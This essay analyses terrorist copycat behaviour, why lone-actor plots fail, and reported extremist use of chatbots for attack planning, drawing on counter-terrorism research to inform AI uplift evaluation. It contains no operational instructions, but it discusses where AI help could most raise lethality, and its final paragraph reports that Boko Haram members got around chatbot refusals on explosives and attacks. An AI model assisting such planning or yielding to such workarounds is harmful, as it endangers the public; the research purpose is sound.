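Most people who hear of an attack, including most extremists, never try to copy it. *Learning from Foes* (Veilleux-Lepage, Daymon and Archambault, 2022) therefore distinguishes diffusion, the passive spread of knowledge about a method, from deliberate adoption. For example, knowledge of suicide bombing has spread worldwide, but groups in several long and violent conflicts have not used it, perhaps because they would lose supporters. The Provisional IRA and the Jewish Defense League both tried hijacking aeroplanes, failed, and gave it up.

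Attackers can copy a method, a type of target or a style of publicity without copying the others. In June 2017, a man drove a van into Muslims outside a mosque in Finsbury Park, north London, and killed one person. He wanted revenge for an attack at London Bridge by supporters of Islamic State, and he copied their use of a van but targeted people of their religion.

When attackers copy each other's publicity, the copying is easiest to document because it leaves a text. *The Contagion and Copycat Effect in Transnational Far-right Terrorism* (Kupper, Christensen and colleagues, 2022) compares manifestos, livestreams, online announcements and writing on equipment from attacks in the United States, New Zealand, Germany, Norway and Sweden. The researchers found so many links between the texts that they describe an emerging genre. According to a summary from GNET, a research network on extremism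 and technology, the study covered ten attacks, all by extreme-right lone actors.

Ten attacks that left such material can't show how common copying is among lone actors in general. A manifesto may also show whom its author admired but not whether the author would have attacked anyway. Copying could change how many people attack or only how they do it, and the texts are much better evidence of its effect on method.

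### Copying among British lone actors

*What Do Closed Source Data Tell Us About Lone Actor Terrorist Behavior?* (Gill, Corner and colleagues, 2022) examines 49 people who carried out or planned lone-actor terrorism in the United Kingdom between 1995 and 2015. Police analysts coded each case from case files, intelligence reports, interviews with officers, public sources and any psychological reports, then removed the names and passed the data to researchers at University College London. About half of the 49 had religious motives, and just under a third were right-wing extremists.

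| Evidence in the files | Share of the 49 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Read or watched propaganda from a wider movement | 87.8% | 43 |
| Learned through virtual sources | 81.6% | 40 |
| Had bomb-making manuals at home | 71.4% | 35 |
| Wrote online of wanting to copy other terrorists | nearly 35% | 17 |
| Read or watched material about other lone actors | 28.6% | 14 |
| Had hands-on training | just over 16% | 8 |

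The 35% could underestimate or overestimate copying. It leaves out anyone who copied an earlier attack without posting about it, but it includes people who posted about copying and then planned something different. It also doesn't distinguish people who wanted to copy a method from those who wanted to copy a target or only wanted the fame.

The sample in VOX-Pol's *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers* is broader than the usual idea of a lone actor. It includes pairs who acted without a group, and individuals whom a group had trained and equipped but who tried to carry out the attack on their own. People who were entirely alone probably had even less hands-on training than the 16% suggests. The sample also starts in 1995, when few people in Britain had internet access, so a single percentage for twenty years may understate how much lone actors were learning online by the end, and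 nobody in the sample had a modern chatbot.

The figures are still useful for thinking about uplift. Most of these people already had written instructions for a conventional weapon, but few had anyone to show them how to use the instructions. For them, uplift is how much more a chatbot helps than the manual they already have, so a test that compares a chatbot with no help at all would exaggerate it. The more important possibility is that a model replaces some of the training, and a test would miss this if it checked only whether the model reveals facts from the manual.

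### Vehicle attacks

Vehicle attacks are a good case for studying how a method spreads because almost anyone can carry one out and people with opposed beliefs have done so. *Violent Extremist Innovation* (Argentino, Maher and Winter, 2021), written for the International Centre for the Study of Radicalisation (ICSR) at King's College London, traces these attacks and compares Salafi-jihadists with racially and ethnically motivated extremists, most of whom are on the far right.

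Islamist militants had used vehicles to deliver bombs since the early 1980s. According to ICSR, Sunni Islamists first used the vehicle itself as the weapon in 2008, when Palestinian militants carried out three such attacks against Israeli civilians within a few months. In 2010, al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen promoted the method in its English-language magazine, with no immediate response. Islamic State's spokesman later mentioned it briefly.

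The turning point came on July 14, 2016, when a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Similar attacks followed in Berlin, London, Barcelona and elsewhere. Far-right attackers adopted the method in 2017, first in Finsbury Park in June and then in August against people protesting a white nationalist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia. In April 2018, a man from the "incel" subculture, whose members blame women for their lack of sexual relationships, killed ten people with a van in Toronto. Argentino and colleagues conclude that the example of the Nice attacker did far more to spread the method than any instruction from al-Qaeda or Islamic State.

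Counts from the Mineta Transportation Institute fit this chronology. Jenkins and Butterworth (2018) analysed 78 vehicle attacks between January 1973 and April 2018. Only 16 took place before 2008, while 30 took place in 2017 and the first four months of 2018. Better reporting may explain some of the increase, since old attacks with few casualties are hard to find, but reporting is unlikely to have improved enough in a year or two to explain the jump after Nice.

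As those 16 early attacks show, people had been driving vehicles into crowds for decades before al-Qaeda recommended it, many of them presumably with no knowledge of one another. A method this simple can occur to people independently, so a later attack isn't necessarily a copy of an earlier one. The Toronto attacker may have learned the method within his own subculture, with little influence from the Nice attack. He named as his inspiration an incel who had killed six people in California in 2014 and had struck pedestrians with a car as well as shooting people.

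The record of far-right attacks is also smaller than it first appears. ICSR reports about 104 incidents in which vehicles struck protesters in the United States between May and September 2020, just under half of them apparently malicious. Jenkins and Butterworth (2025) report in *Update on Vehicle Rammings* that they examined the 52 such incidents they could identify and judged 19 clearly malicious, 16 possibly malicious and nine clearly accidental. Almost all the hostile drivers had tried to intimidate the marchers, not kill them. The researchers left the incidents out of their main database because they considered them a different phenomenon.

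That database had grown to 324 attacks by July 2025, including 27 from the previous nine months, eight of them ideological. Jenkins and Butterworth interpret such clusters as contagion, in which one attack inspires another. Their counts only modestly support this. They list 270 attacks worldwide since 2013, or about 16 in an average nine months. If attacks happened independently and at a constant rate, the chance of 27 or more in any given nine-month period would be less than 1%. But the researchers singled out this period because it was busy, and the chance that at least one of the roughly 17 such periods since 2013 would be this busy is over 10%.

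The Nice attack also did not start a lasting rise in ideological attacks. In the wealthy democracies that Jenkins and Butterworth track, the trend in ideological vehicle attacks has been flat since 2013, although it is rising in the United States. They contrast this with airline hijackings, which rose from 28 in 1968 to 84 in 1969 and stayed above 50 a year until 1972. None of the 225 hijackers in 1968 and 1969 died, and many received asylum. By 1972, about 18% were dying, and hijackings fell steeply after that as airports began to screen every passenger. About 27% of vehicle attackers have died. Jenkins and Butterworth suggest that the risk of death limits copying, which is plausible for attackers who hope to escape but not for those who expect to die.

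### What the far right did not copy

Far-right extremists took up vehicle attacks within a year of Nice, but they were slower to adopt other Islamic State methods. Veilleux-Lepage and colleagues compared three technologies. The far right copied Islamic State's move from open social media to messaging apps such as Telegram, but it made little use of armed drones and relied far less on bots, the automated accounts that Islamic State used to keep its propaganda online.

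The researchers attribute these differences to the technology, the group and the channels through which knowledge travels. Messaging apps were easy to use, both movements faced pressure from social media companies, and Islamic State had published advice in English. Drones were expensive and complicated, and the far right already had methods it considered proven, such as mass shootings. The far right also had less need for bots because social media companies were removing its content less aggressively.

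This is a framework more than a test, because it covers only three technologies and the researchers constructed their explanations after seeing what happened. It does fit the vehicle attacks. Using a car requires no new skill, supplier or permission, so the only obvious barrier to copying was hostility between the two movements, and that barrier proved weak. The Magdeburg attack of December 2024 may be another example. According to *A Global History of Right-wing Terrorism*, a Saudi-born doctor who drove into a Christmas market there, killing six people, appeared to be motivated by hostility to Islam and had sought contact with the far right. An Islamic State supporter had attacked a Christmas market in Berlin in the same way eight years earlier. It is unknown whether the doctor had that attack in mind, and Jenkins and Butterworth consider his motive unclear.

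### Copying or common causes

Shared grievances and easy access to a weapon can produce clusters of attacks that look exactly like copying. If two men in different cities drive into crowds in the same month, the second may have copied the first, or both may have been angry about the same war and had a car but no gun. Islamic State was also encouraging supporters to use vehicles around the time of the Nice attack, so some of the later attackers may have been responding to that appeal rather than to one another. The spread of vehicle attacks to the far right is better evidence of copying, because far-right attackers weren't taking instructions from Islamic State.

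An attacker's own words can sometimes settle whether he copied someone else. For large numbers of cases, researchers look for patterns in timing or geography that copying would produce and common causes would not. On timing, Gill, Braddock and colleagues cite Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), who analysed 1,101 attempted hijackings and found that copycat behaviour significantly raised the rate. On geography, *The Contagious Diffusion of Worldwide Terrorism* uses methods from the study of crime to separate increases in terrorism between 1970 and 2013 that spread across shared borders from those that did not. Borders are a sensible place to look for copying between organisations, but they are of little help with a lone actor in Canada who watches a video from New Zealand.

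Polo's *How Terrorism Spreads* (2020) is one of the most thorough attempts to rule out common causes. Polo examined when organisations acting in the name of ethnic groups around the world began to use terrorism at home, from 1970 to 2009. In Polo's theory, a group that hears about another's terrorism copies it only if it identifies with the other group and is capable of terrorism itself. It is more likely to identify with the other group if governments exclude both from power, and it can become capable more easily if the other group is close enough to provide training, weapons and contacts.

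The main statistical model is:

**y\* = ρWy\* + Xβ + ε**

Here y\* is each group's underlying tendency to use terrorism. X contains conditions at home, such as discrimination, civil war and national income, and β measures their effects. W is a grid recording which groups are connected, meaning politically excluded and near each other. ε covers everything else. The number of interest, ρ, measures how strongly a group's tendency depends on those of the groups connected to it. If no group copied another and X captured all the common causes, ρ would be zero. Polo estimated it at 0.49 for the 1990s and 0.54 for the 2000s.

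In a related model, Polo found that a group that faced discrimination was about five times as likely to use terrorism if at least one excluded group nearby had done so the year before. Polo also calculated that about half of the total effect of discrimination on terrorism came through groups influencing one another rather than directly from conditions at home.

The checks are the most persuasive part. Nearby terrorism by leftist or purely religious organisations had no consistent effect on a group's behaviour, and neither did terrorism by ethnic groups that shared in political power. Both should have predicted a group's behaviour if something about a dangerous region were driving everyone to violence. The result also held when Polo removed civil wars, allowed for worldwide shocks in particular years, and counted only groups in neighbouring countries, which have no reason to compete for the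 same supporters. The checks don't rule out every common cause, however. If a smuggler began to arm several excluded groups in one region, much the same pattern would appear without any copying.

Polo's theory excludes lone actors, and one of the checks suggests why the result may not apply to them. When Polo connected excluded groups regardless of distance, the effect disappeared, so there was no sign that groups copied others they knew only from the media. The British lone actors seem to have copied this way, since most of them learned online. The difference is probably due to the capability each needs. An organisation needs people, weapons and training to sustain a campaign, and mostly gets them from nearby allies, while a person planning one attack with a car needs almost nothing. For harder methods, lone actors face the same obstacle as Polo's groups and usually have no experienced ally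 to help. An AI model that could provide some of that help would let people copy harder attacks from further away.

### Predicting attacks from past ones

If most attackers copy, past attacks are a good guide to most of next year's. An evaluator predicting which conventional methods lone actors will try could start with recent ones, particularly those used in attacks that killed many people and got a lot of attention. The evaluator should pool attacks across ideologies. Someone who kept separate lists for jihadists and the far right would have had no reason to expect the Finsbury Park attack, although its method had been in the news for a year.

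Base rates come from recorded attacks, so they miss the first use of a method and can badly underestimate the first use that succeeds on a large scale. In June 2016, an evaluator would have found dozens of recorded vehicle attacks but none that had killed anything like 86 people, and might reasonably have ranked the method low. Propaganda would also have been a poor guide, because al-Qaeda had recommended the method six years earlier and few people had followed the advice.

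Copying also complicates risk models that estimate the number of attackers and the damage per attack separately, such as the one by Murray and colleagues. A spectacular success publicizes the method, and more people may then attempt it. If AI helped one person carry out an unusually deadly attack, the harm could include later attacks by people who had never used AI.

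## Why lone actors' plots fail, and whether they learn

A lone actor can copy a method that worked for someone else and still fail. Police catch many lone actors before they attack, and many of those who do attack kill nobody. Better information could prevent only some of these failures, which limits how much difference an AI model could make.

### How 55 lone actors prepared

Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, studied 55 lone-actor cases from Europe and North America between 1986 and 2015. They ranked the 119 cases that Gill, Horgan and Deckert assembled for *Bombing Alone* (2014), which they considered the most complete dataset of its kind, by how much information existed about the preparations. They kept 43 and added 12 other well-documented cases. They coded 198 variables for each person, mostly from public sources. About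 three-quarters carried out an attack, and police arrested the rest at an advanced stage of preparation.

At least 71% of these people had a rudimentary plan, and only 11% attacked spontaneously. Practical constraints, such as how well a target was protected, influenced the choice of target in 60% of cases. But few had much skill. Although 62% chose firearms and 44% tried to build explosives, only 15% had a military or paramilitary background, 35% took firearms training and 33% practised shooting on their own. The share who took firearms training could be as high as 64%, because Schuurman and colleagues found no information about it in 29% of cases. They suggest that this inexperience may explain why lone actors kill fewer people than groups do.

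The lone actors were also bad at keeping secrets. Only 26% took any measures to hide the plot. "Leakage", the disclosure of intent or plans before an attack, was very common. Most (86%) told other people about their extremist convictions, 58% gave others the idea that they were involved in something suspicious and possibly violent, and 26% revealed a specific intention, such as whom they meant to kill. On average, the leakage began years before the attack. Nearly half came into contact with the authorities while preparing, often over something unrelated, and the authorities already suspected 27% of involvement in terrorism.

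About 62% of the lone actors had contact with other extremists, and 29% got outside help with their preparations, which in some cases included guidance on weapons.

Many lone actors seem to have started gathering the means for violence before thinking much about how they would use them. Schuurman and colleagues infer that some people choose what to attempt based on what they are able to do, and they argue that few stay motivated to attack unless they believe they can succeed. If so, a chatbot that made an attack look feasible could increase the number of attempts even if its advice was poor.

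### How many people lone actors kill

Schuurman and colleagues cite an average of 0.62 deaths per lone-actor attack, against about 1.60 for group attacks. These figures come from a 2012 book by Ramón Spaaij, not from their own 55 cases. The researchers add that the United States is different. The political scientist Brian Phillips found that lone actors there are significantly more lethal, and Turner, Chermak and Freilich found that their attacks are more severe than those of other terrorists, particularly when injuries are counted as well as deaths.

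The usual explanation is that guns are easier to get in the United States. If that is right, access to a weapon matters more than knowledge, because Americans and Europeans can read the same instructions and get the same advice from an AI model, which can't supply a gun.

A newer database supports the American finding, but less strongly than its headline suggests. *Domestic Terrorism Offender-Level Database (DTOLD)* (McBride, Strayer and colleagues, 2025) covers the life histories of 319 people who carried out attacks in the United States between 2001 and 2020. It leaves out Islamists because it counts only extremism with domestic origins. The researchers gave each person an affiliation score based on 20 variables, such as whether they had accomplices or had trained with a group, rather than sorting people into lone actors and group members. Most people scored between the extremes, which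 suggests that being alone is a matter of degree.

People in the least affiliated quarter killed an average of 1.7 people each, compared with 0.35 in the most affiliated quarter. But the higher figure includes the gunman who killed 60 people in Las Vegas in 2017, whose motive investigators never established. Without him, the average falls to about 1.0, not far above the next quarter's 0.75. When McBride and colleagues looked only at attacks that hurt somebody, they found no significant difference in deaths between the quarters. Many of the most affiliated people were environmental and animal rights extremists, who mostly attacked property. So the data show that less affiliated attackers are more likely to hurt people, but not that they are more competent at it.

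The researchers also had to fill in missing details about affiliation. They used the most common value among lethal or nonlethal attackers, depending on which group the attacker belonged to. This could have created part of the difference they were trying to measure.

Averages hide how uneven the outcomes are. Of the 319 people, 182 neither killed nor injured anyone, and 64 killed at least one person. The Las Vegas attack accounts for about a quarter of the 236 deaths. In 2022 the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security judged lone actors to be the most lethal domestic extremist threat, and CNA (2025) writes that research supports that judgment. This is compatible with most lone actors failing, since a few very deadly attacks can outweigh many failures.

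### Four ways to fail

A plot can end because the plotter gives up, because somebody stops it, because the weapon doesn't work, or because the attack goes badly. The best figures on the last three come from *The Mobilization Puzzle* (Jensen, Doody and colleagues, 2023), which coded 1,201 premeditated plots to hurt people or destroy property in the United States between 1990 and 2021. The data include groups, but people acting alone were responsible for 72% of the mass-casualty plots in the last decade of the period. CSIS's *Adapting to the New Terrorism Landscape 25 Years After 9/11* reports that American perpetrators now almost always act alone or with one or two others.

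| Outcome | Property crimes | Plots to hurt one to three people | Plots to hurt four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foiled before an attempt | 14.4% | 41.4% | 63.8% |
| Failed through error or a faulty weapon | 9.1% | 7.0% | 8.3% |
| Weapon used, goal not achieved | 0.4% | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Goal achieved | 76.1% | 46.1% | 9.1% |

**Abandonment** is the hardest to count, because someone who quietly gives up usually leaves no record. Information could keep a person going if they were about to quit because the plot looked too difficult, but it would do little to change the mind of someone who had second thoughts about killing or whose life had improved.

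Encouragement might do more than information to help a lone attacker. Gartenstein-Ross, Clarke and Shear (2020), in *Terrorists and Technological Innovation*, describe a man who lost his nerve just before a bombing in Germany in July 2016. An Islamic State handler messaging him from abroad talked him out of his doubts. The bomb injured 15 people and killed only the bomber. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues think he might have called off the attack without the handler. A test that checks only whether a model gives accurate technical answers would miss this kind of help.

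Detection ends more plots than any other recorded cause. Members of the public alerted the police to about a third of the mass-casualty plots that were foiled, informants or undercover officers to about a quarter, and family or friends to nearly a tenth. The pattern seems to have continued in 2025. *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026), from ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism, counted 39 attacks and 35 disrupted plots that year, by groups as well as individuals. The attacks killed 50 people, far more than the year before, but the authorities stopped nearly half of the known cases.

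More information would probably not have saved most of these plots. The precautions that lone actors neglect are often simple, and Schuurman and colleagues attribute this neglect to inexperience, carelessness and a desire for infamy. Advice can make up for inexperience, but it can't make someone careful or stop them from seeking attention.

Some lone actors keep quiet about their plans, and they are among the most dangerous. Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, avoided revealing his plans or attracting attention. Detection stops nearly eight times as many mass-casualty plots as technical failure does, so an AI model that made plotters even slightly more discreet could do more harm than one that corrected their technical mistakes.

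**Technical failure** is where information is most obviously useful, since a person whose weapon doesn't work may have misunderstood something. But information can't replace practice, materials or the tacit knowledge that instructions leave out. Technical failure is the smallest category in the table for mass-casualty plots, at about 8%.

**Poor execution** is more common. Among attackers who intended to hurt at least four people and used a weapon, two-thirds hurt fewer. Better planning might have helped some of them, as Brobst fears, but advice would have done less to prevent panic, bad aim or victims fighting back.

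If better information fixed every technical failure and every badly executed attack among the mass-casualty plots but had no effect on detection, the share that achieved their goal would, by these figures, rise from about 9% to about 36%. No real source of advice could do that well, so the true effect on this share would be much smaller. But this rough calculation leaves out any increase in the number of plots, and how many people a successful attacker kills beyond the first four.

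AI could also reduce harm if it led attackers to swap guns for more ambitious weapons. Jensen and colleagues found that plots involving hard-to-acquire weapons were significantly less likely to succeed. They explain that complicated weapons take longer to prepare and give outsiders more to notice.

### Who is missing from the data

Each of these datasets leaves out a different group of people. McBride and colleagues took their cases from the Global Terrorism Database, which excludes foiled plots, so their sample includes nobody whom the police stopped in time. They also could not identify a perpetrator for 237 of the 599 attacks in their period. Some of those attackers presumably went unidentified because they were more careful than average, so the known attackers would be more careless than attackers in general.

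Jensen and colleagues include foiled plots, but only when the authorities arrested, charged or convicted someone. One of their two definitions of failure includes a decision to abandon the attack, while the other requires an attempt to use the weapon. Under either definition, most abandoned plots are missing. Some of the foiled plots might never have become attacks, because informants were involved in many cases and it is hard to know what the plotter would have done without them. The true failure rate could therefore be higher or lower than the recorded one.

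Schuurman and colleagues deliberately chose well-documented cases, which is reasonable for a study of preparation but probably exaggerates how often lone actors reveal their plans. A man who talked about his plans for years is more likely to be well documented, because journalists can interview the people he told. One researcher did all the coding, and nobody tested whether a second person would have coded the cases the same way. The team had police files for only five of the 55 people. Most of the cases also predate 2011, so they are weak evidence about people who grew up with social media, let alone chatbots.

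These choices affect the leakage figures. McBride and colleagues found leakage in 31.6% of their cases when they counted only warnings, threats, announcements and social media posts related to the attack, and in 59.7% when they added warning signs such as an obsessive interest in firearms or mass violence. Both figures are well below the 86% who shared their convictions in the other study, partly because the definitions differ and partly because people who leak are more likely to be stopped and so never enter a database of attacks. McBride and colleagues had every case coded twice, but they too relied on public sources and generally found less about people whose attacks got little attention.

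High rates of leakage also do not make attackers easy to identify, because many people express extremist views or make threats and never do anything violent. Jensen and colleagues criticise earlier research, including the study of 119 lone actors by Gill, Horgan and Deckert, for looking only at people who became violent, with no comparison group. McBride and colleagues warn against using their own data to predict who will attack.

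### The adoption curve

Today's failures may still be a poor guide if attackers improve with practice. Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones (2019), in *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?*, propose that violent groups tend to adopt a new technology in four stages:

1. In early adoption, the group tries the technology and mostly fails.
2. During iteration, companies improve the product for ordinary customers, and the group benefits from the improvements while it experiments.
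3. At the breakthrough, the group's success rate rises sharply.
4. In competition, governments and companies develop countermeasures, and the group tries to get round them.

The researchers compare early attempts to the imperfect first version of a product that a start-up releases to learn from its customers. On this view, officials who dismiss a bungled attack may miss the first step toward a worse one.

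In a 2020 article, Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues use the attack in Halle, Germany, as their example of early failure. On Yom Kippur, October 9, 2019, a man attacked a synagogue with homemade guns. He killed two people, but the guns jammed three times, which probably saved many lives. He had written that one of his aims was to prove that improvised weapons were viable. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues argue that it would be a mistake to conclude from his failure that such weapons will stay unreliable.

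Islamic State succeeded with drones after earlier attackers had failed. Aum Shinrikyo's remote-controlled helicopter crashed in 1994, and in 2011 the American authorities arrested a man who planned to attack Washington with model aircraft. Cheap drones that almost anyone could fly became popular around 2014, and Islamic State began using them for surveillance that year. In October 2016 one of its armed drones killed two Kurdish fighters and injured two French soldiers, and many more soon followed. By 2018 researchers at Bard College had counted 155 manufacturers of systems to stop drones.

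This is a less tidy case of learning than the curve makes it look. Aum, the man arrested in 2011 and Islamic State had no evident connection, and nothing suggests that Islamic State learned from the other two. Much of the improvement came from drone manufacturers, and the rest came from Islamic State's own organisation, which had a bureaucracy to buy drones and components.

The curve is also hard to prove wrong. The 2019 study allows for technologies that never reach the breakthrough stage, and for a brilliant first success that leads to a series of disappointments, so nearly any sequence of events would fit. Violent groups eventually mastered both of the study's main cases, drones and social media. To find out how often early failure leads to success, researchers would also have to follow the technologies that attackers tried and dropped.

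### Learning without an organisation

The curve describes organisations. Under the 2019 study's definition, an organisation has learned something only when it no longer depends on the person who first learned it. A lone actor has no colleagues to pass lessons on to and rarely gets a second attempt.

There are exceptions. About a third of the people in Jensen and colleagues' data took part in more than one plot, though this includes financial crimes and people who worked in groups. Among the 172 attackers whose expectations McBride and colleagues could establish, 58% expected to escape. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, sent and planted bombs for 17 years, which gave him time to learn from his mistakes, but few lone actors stay active for nearly that long.

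For most lone actors, then, learning has to pass from one person to another, and publicity is the most obvious route. The 2019 study calls learning by watching others "vicarious" and says its main limitation is that outsiders usually see only the public part of what somebody did. Anyone who followed the news from Halle could learn that the guns had jammed, but they would have needed much more than a news report to learn why and what to do about it. Another attacker might reasonably have concluded that homemade guns were a bad idea and chosen something else, whereas an organisation that had invested in the technology would have had more reason to fix it.

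Online communities could carry more detail, because members can ask questions and discuss what went wrong. The research that Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues cite shows mainly that these communities draw in isolated people and strengthen their commitment to a shared identity. That could increase the number of people who attempt an attack, but the research is weak evidence that the communities make members more skilful.

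Islamic State's handlers offer better evidence that individuals can benefit from somebody else's experience. One of the first, a British hacker called Junaid Hussain, recruited many people online, but the police arrested almost all of them. His successors communicated more securely, and more of their recruits managed to attack. Although each recruit usually had only one attempt, the organisation could change its methods after each arrest. A lone actor with a handler could therefore be further along the curve without having learned anything personally.

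If lone actors without handlers were also learning from one another, their results should have improved over time. In the United States, the share of plots that failed through error or a faulty weapon fell from 16.2% in 2001–2010 to 5.8% in 2011–2021. Over the same period, the share involving explosives fell from nearly half to 31.5%, while the share involving firearms almost doubled. Plotters apparently reduced their technical failures by choosing weapons that manufacturers had already made reliable, and there is no sign that they mastered the difficult ones. The share of plots that achieved their goals barely changed, at about 25% in both decades, because the police foiled more of them. These figures can't settle the question, because they also cover groups and because the mix of plots shifted from property crime towards mass violence.

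The second stage of the curve is the one that best fits individuals, because it doesn't require them to learn. When a company makes a product cheaper and easier to use, a first-time buyer benefits from every improvement. AI models improve in the same way. They could also help a person learn from someone else's failure, though the public record may not contain enough information to explain why the failure happened.

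## What attackers have done with AI so far

Researchers at the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague have identified at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 in which the plotters used generative AI. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova, October 2026) analyses twelve violent plots in which the plotters got help from chatbots, and compares them with what experts had expected. It covers the use of AI to prepare attacks and excludes propaganda, which many militants and sympathisers already use AI to make.

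Eleven cases is few compared with the 74 attacks and disrupted plots that ISD counted in the United States in 2025 alone, though the two organisations define their cases differently. The true number of AI-assisted plots is probably higher, because investigators may not look at a suspect's chats or may not make them public. When police in Montreal arrested a teenager in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, they alleged that he had used AI "in the potential planning of an attack". Few other details are public, so he could have asked a chatbot one question or consulted it for months.

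Clara Broekaert and Lucas Webber keep a database of attacks and plots in 2025 whose perpetrators used AI for planning. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) describes people using AI to learn about subjects from secrecy to explosives, to make images of the attack they had in mind, and to refine their plans in conversation. Search engines and manuals already provide much of the same information, but they can't discuss a plan with the user. It is hard to say whether the images made anyone more dangerous, although they could have helped a plotter stay committed.

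Broekaert and Webber also report a notable rise in such cases during 2025. Some rise was bound to happen as chatbots became popular, just as more attackers used search engines once everyone else did. To show that AI was leading to more attacks, researchers would need to find that the total number of plots also rose, or that plotters who used AI succeeded more often than those who didn't.

### Weapons and outcomes

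In the best-known case, a US Army Special Forces soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International hotel in Las Vegas in January 2025 and died by suicide. According to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*, he had used ChatGPT to find guidance on explosives and tactics. He had far more training than the novice in the developers' threat models, and he could presumably have found much of this guidance without a chatbot.

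GNET, McElroy's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026), and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1625* describe some of the other cases. The strength of the evidence that AI was involved varies a good deal.

| Case | Reported use of AI | Basis for the report | Weapon and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Guidance on explosives and tactics | Press and research accounts | Vehicle explosion; the attacker died |
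| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | Writing a manifesto and preparing | Allegation, though some researchers state it as fact | Stabbing at a school; three girls attacked |
| New York, June 2025 | Help with making a device | The suspect's own claim | Explosive device thrown onto subway tracks; arrest |
| New Delhi, November 2025 | Research on bomb-making | Finding by Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit | Deadly explosion at the Red Fort |
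| Paris | Research on explosives | Allegation by French investigators | Alleged bomb plot |
| Montreal, August 2026 | Possible planning | Allegation by police | Suspected plan for a school attack; arrest |

Every known weapon in the table is conventional. Terrorists were already using such weapons, judging by the Europol figures for 2024 cited in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026). Those figures include 22 arsons, 11 bombings, eight stabbings and six shootings, and terrorists used generative AI that year for propaganda and hate speech.

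Experts had warned of much more exotic uses. ICCT's list of known risks includes AI-designed weapons, including biological ones; cyberattacks; attacks with drones or autonomous vehicles; chatbots that radicalise their users; and new grievances and targets created by AI itself, such as data centres and the heads of AI companies. Other experts expected less. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, forecast that AI would lower barriers to propaganda, recruitment and planning but would not transform terrorism overnight. The public cases fit this forecast better, but they can't refute the warnings, because a handful of cases would be unlikely to include a rare event even if AI had made it several times more likely.

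The warning about radicalisation is harder to check against a list of weapons. A July 2026 GNET article argues that when a chatbot reflects a person's language and reasoning back to them, the person feels they reached the resulting beliefs on their own. Deradicalisation programmes usually rely on there being an outside influence to reject, and the person then sees none. If this happens often, AI's main effect could be on how many people want to attack, which capability tests don't measure.

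### Why "linked" does not mean "caused"

The highest count comes from Tech Against Terrorism, the London-based organisation that investigated the New Delhi case. Its press release *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports more than 30 public cases in which AI "acted as an operational assistant", involving at least 11 AI tools and "linked to" more than 70 deaths. The organisation published these figures in July alongside a benchmark of how AI models respond to terrorism-related requests. Its count is higher than ICCT's partly because it covers mass violence as well as terrorism and isn't limited to Europe and North America.

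It would be a mistake to read the figure as 70 people killed by AI. A death is linked to AI if the killer used an AI tool in some operational way beforehand. To say how many deaths AI caused, someone would have to estimate how many people the same attackers would have killed without it:

**deaths caused by AI = deaths that occurred − deaths that would have occurred without AI**

Suppose a man kills five people after asking a chatbot for advice, and would have killed four without it. All five deaths are linked to AI, but AI added only one. If he would never have attacked without the chatbot's encouragement, it contributed to all five. If the advice was bad and he would otherwise have killed seven, the chatbot reduced the death toll by two, but a tracker would still record five linked deaths.

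The New Delhi explosion shows how far apart the two numbers could be. McElroy reports, citing Tech Against Terrorism, that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the attack. All the deaths in the explosion are linked to AI in this sense, even if the cell would have built the same bomb from al-Qaeda's own manuals. The cell may also have had members or contacts with experience, which most lone actors don't.

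GNET includes the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in a cluster of "AI-linked" cases that began with Las Vegas. The label means that AI played some part in a case, which could be anything from a confession typed to a chatbot to detailed help with a plan. A count of such cases would measure how often attackers use AI, and it could keep growing even if the help were worthless.

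Much of the evidence also comes from people with a stake in how the case is described. A suspect who says AI helped him may be telling the truth, boasting, or trying to share the blame. Prosecutors may emphasise a chat log because it can be good evidence of intent even if the answers were useless. Journalists are more likely to report that a suspect used a chatbot than that he used a library book.

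GNET's researchers found it hard to tell what difference AI had made in Las Vegas, Pirkkala or New York. In September 2025, David Wells (cited by Kempkey and colleagues) similarly found no public case in which generative AI had clearly provided a capability that would have been hard to get by other means.

### Boko Haram's AI units

The strongest evidence that violent people use AI regularly in their operations concerns an organisation, Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in north-eastern Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members and published the results in July 2026. Both of the group's main factions used AI, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The tools included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Fighters asked for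 help with weapons before an attack, for changes in tactics during it, and afterwards for an assessment of what had gone wrong.

The factions could use these reviews to learn from failure. One former fighter told Juelich that the group had once sent 200 men into an attack and lost 60. He said AI helped the group learn that sending only 20 sometimes made more sense. An experienced officer could have given the same advice, so AI may have substituted for an adviser the group lacked or ignored.

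The factions organised their use of AI much as a company might. Foreign operatives, some of them from Islamic State, began training selected commanders in about 2023, and one session reportedly brought together 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. Both factions then set up dedicated units of five to 20 people, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. The units managed paid subscriptions, put questions to the models and turned the answers into advice for commanders. Lower-ranking fighters generally couldn't use the tools and had to pass their questions up. The knowledge therefore belonged to the organisation and could outlast any one member, unlike the skills Islamic State lost when its engineers died in Mosul.

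The models sometimes refused requests about explosives, weapons or attacks, but former members said people with enough training could get around the refusals. Juelich did not test whether the same people could get past the latest safeguards. AI companies say their safeguards have improved significantly since 2024, when most of the reported use took place.

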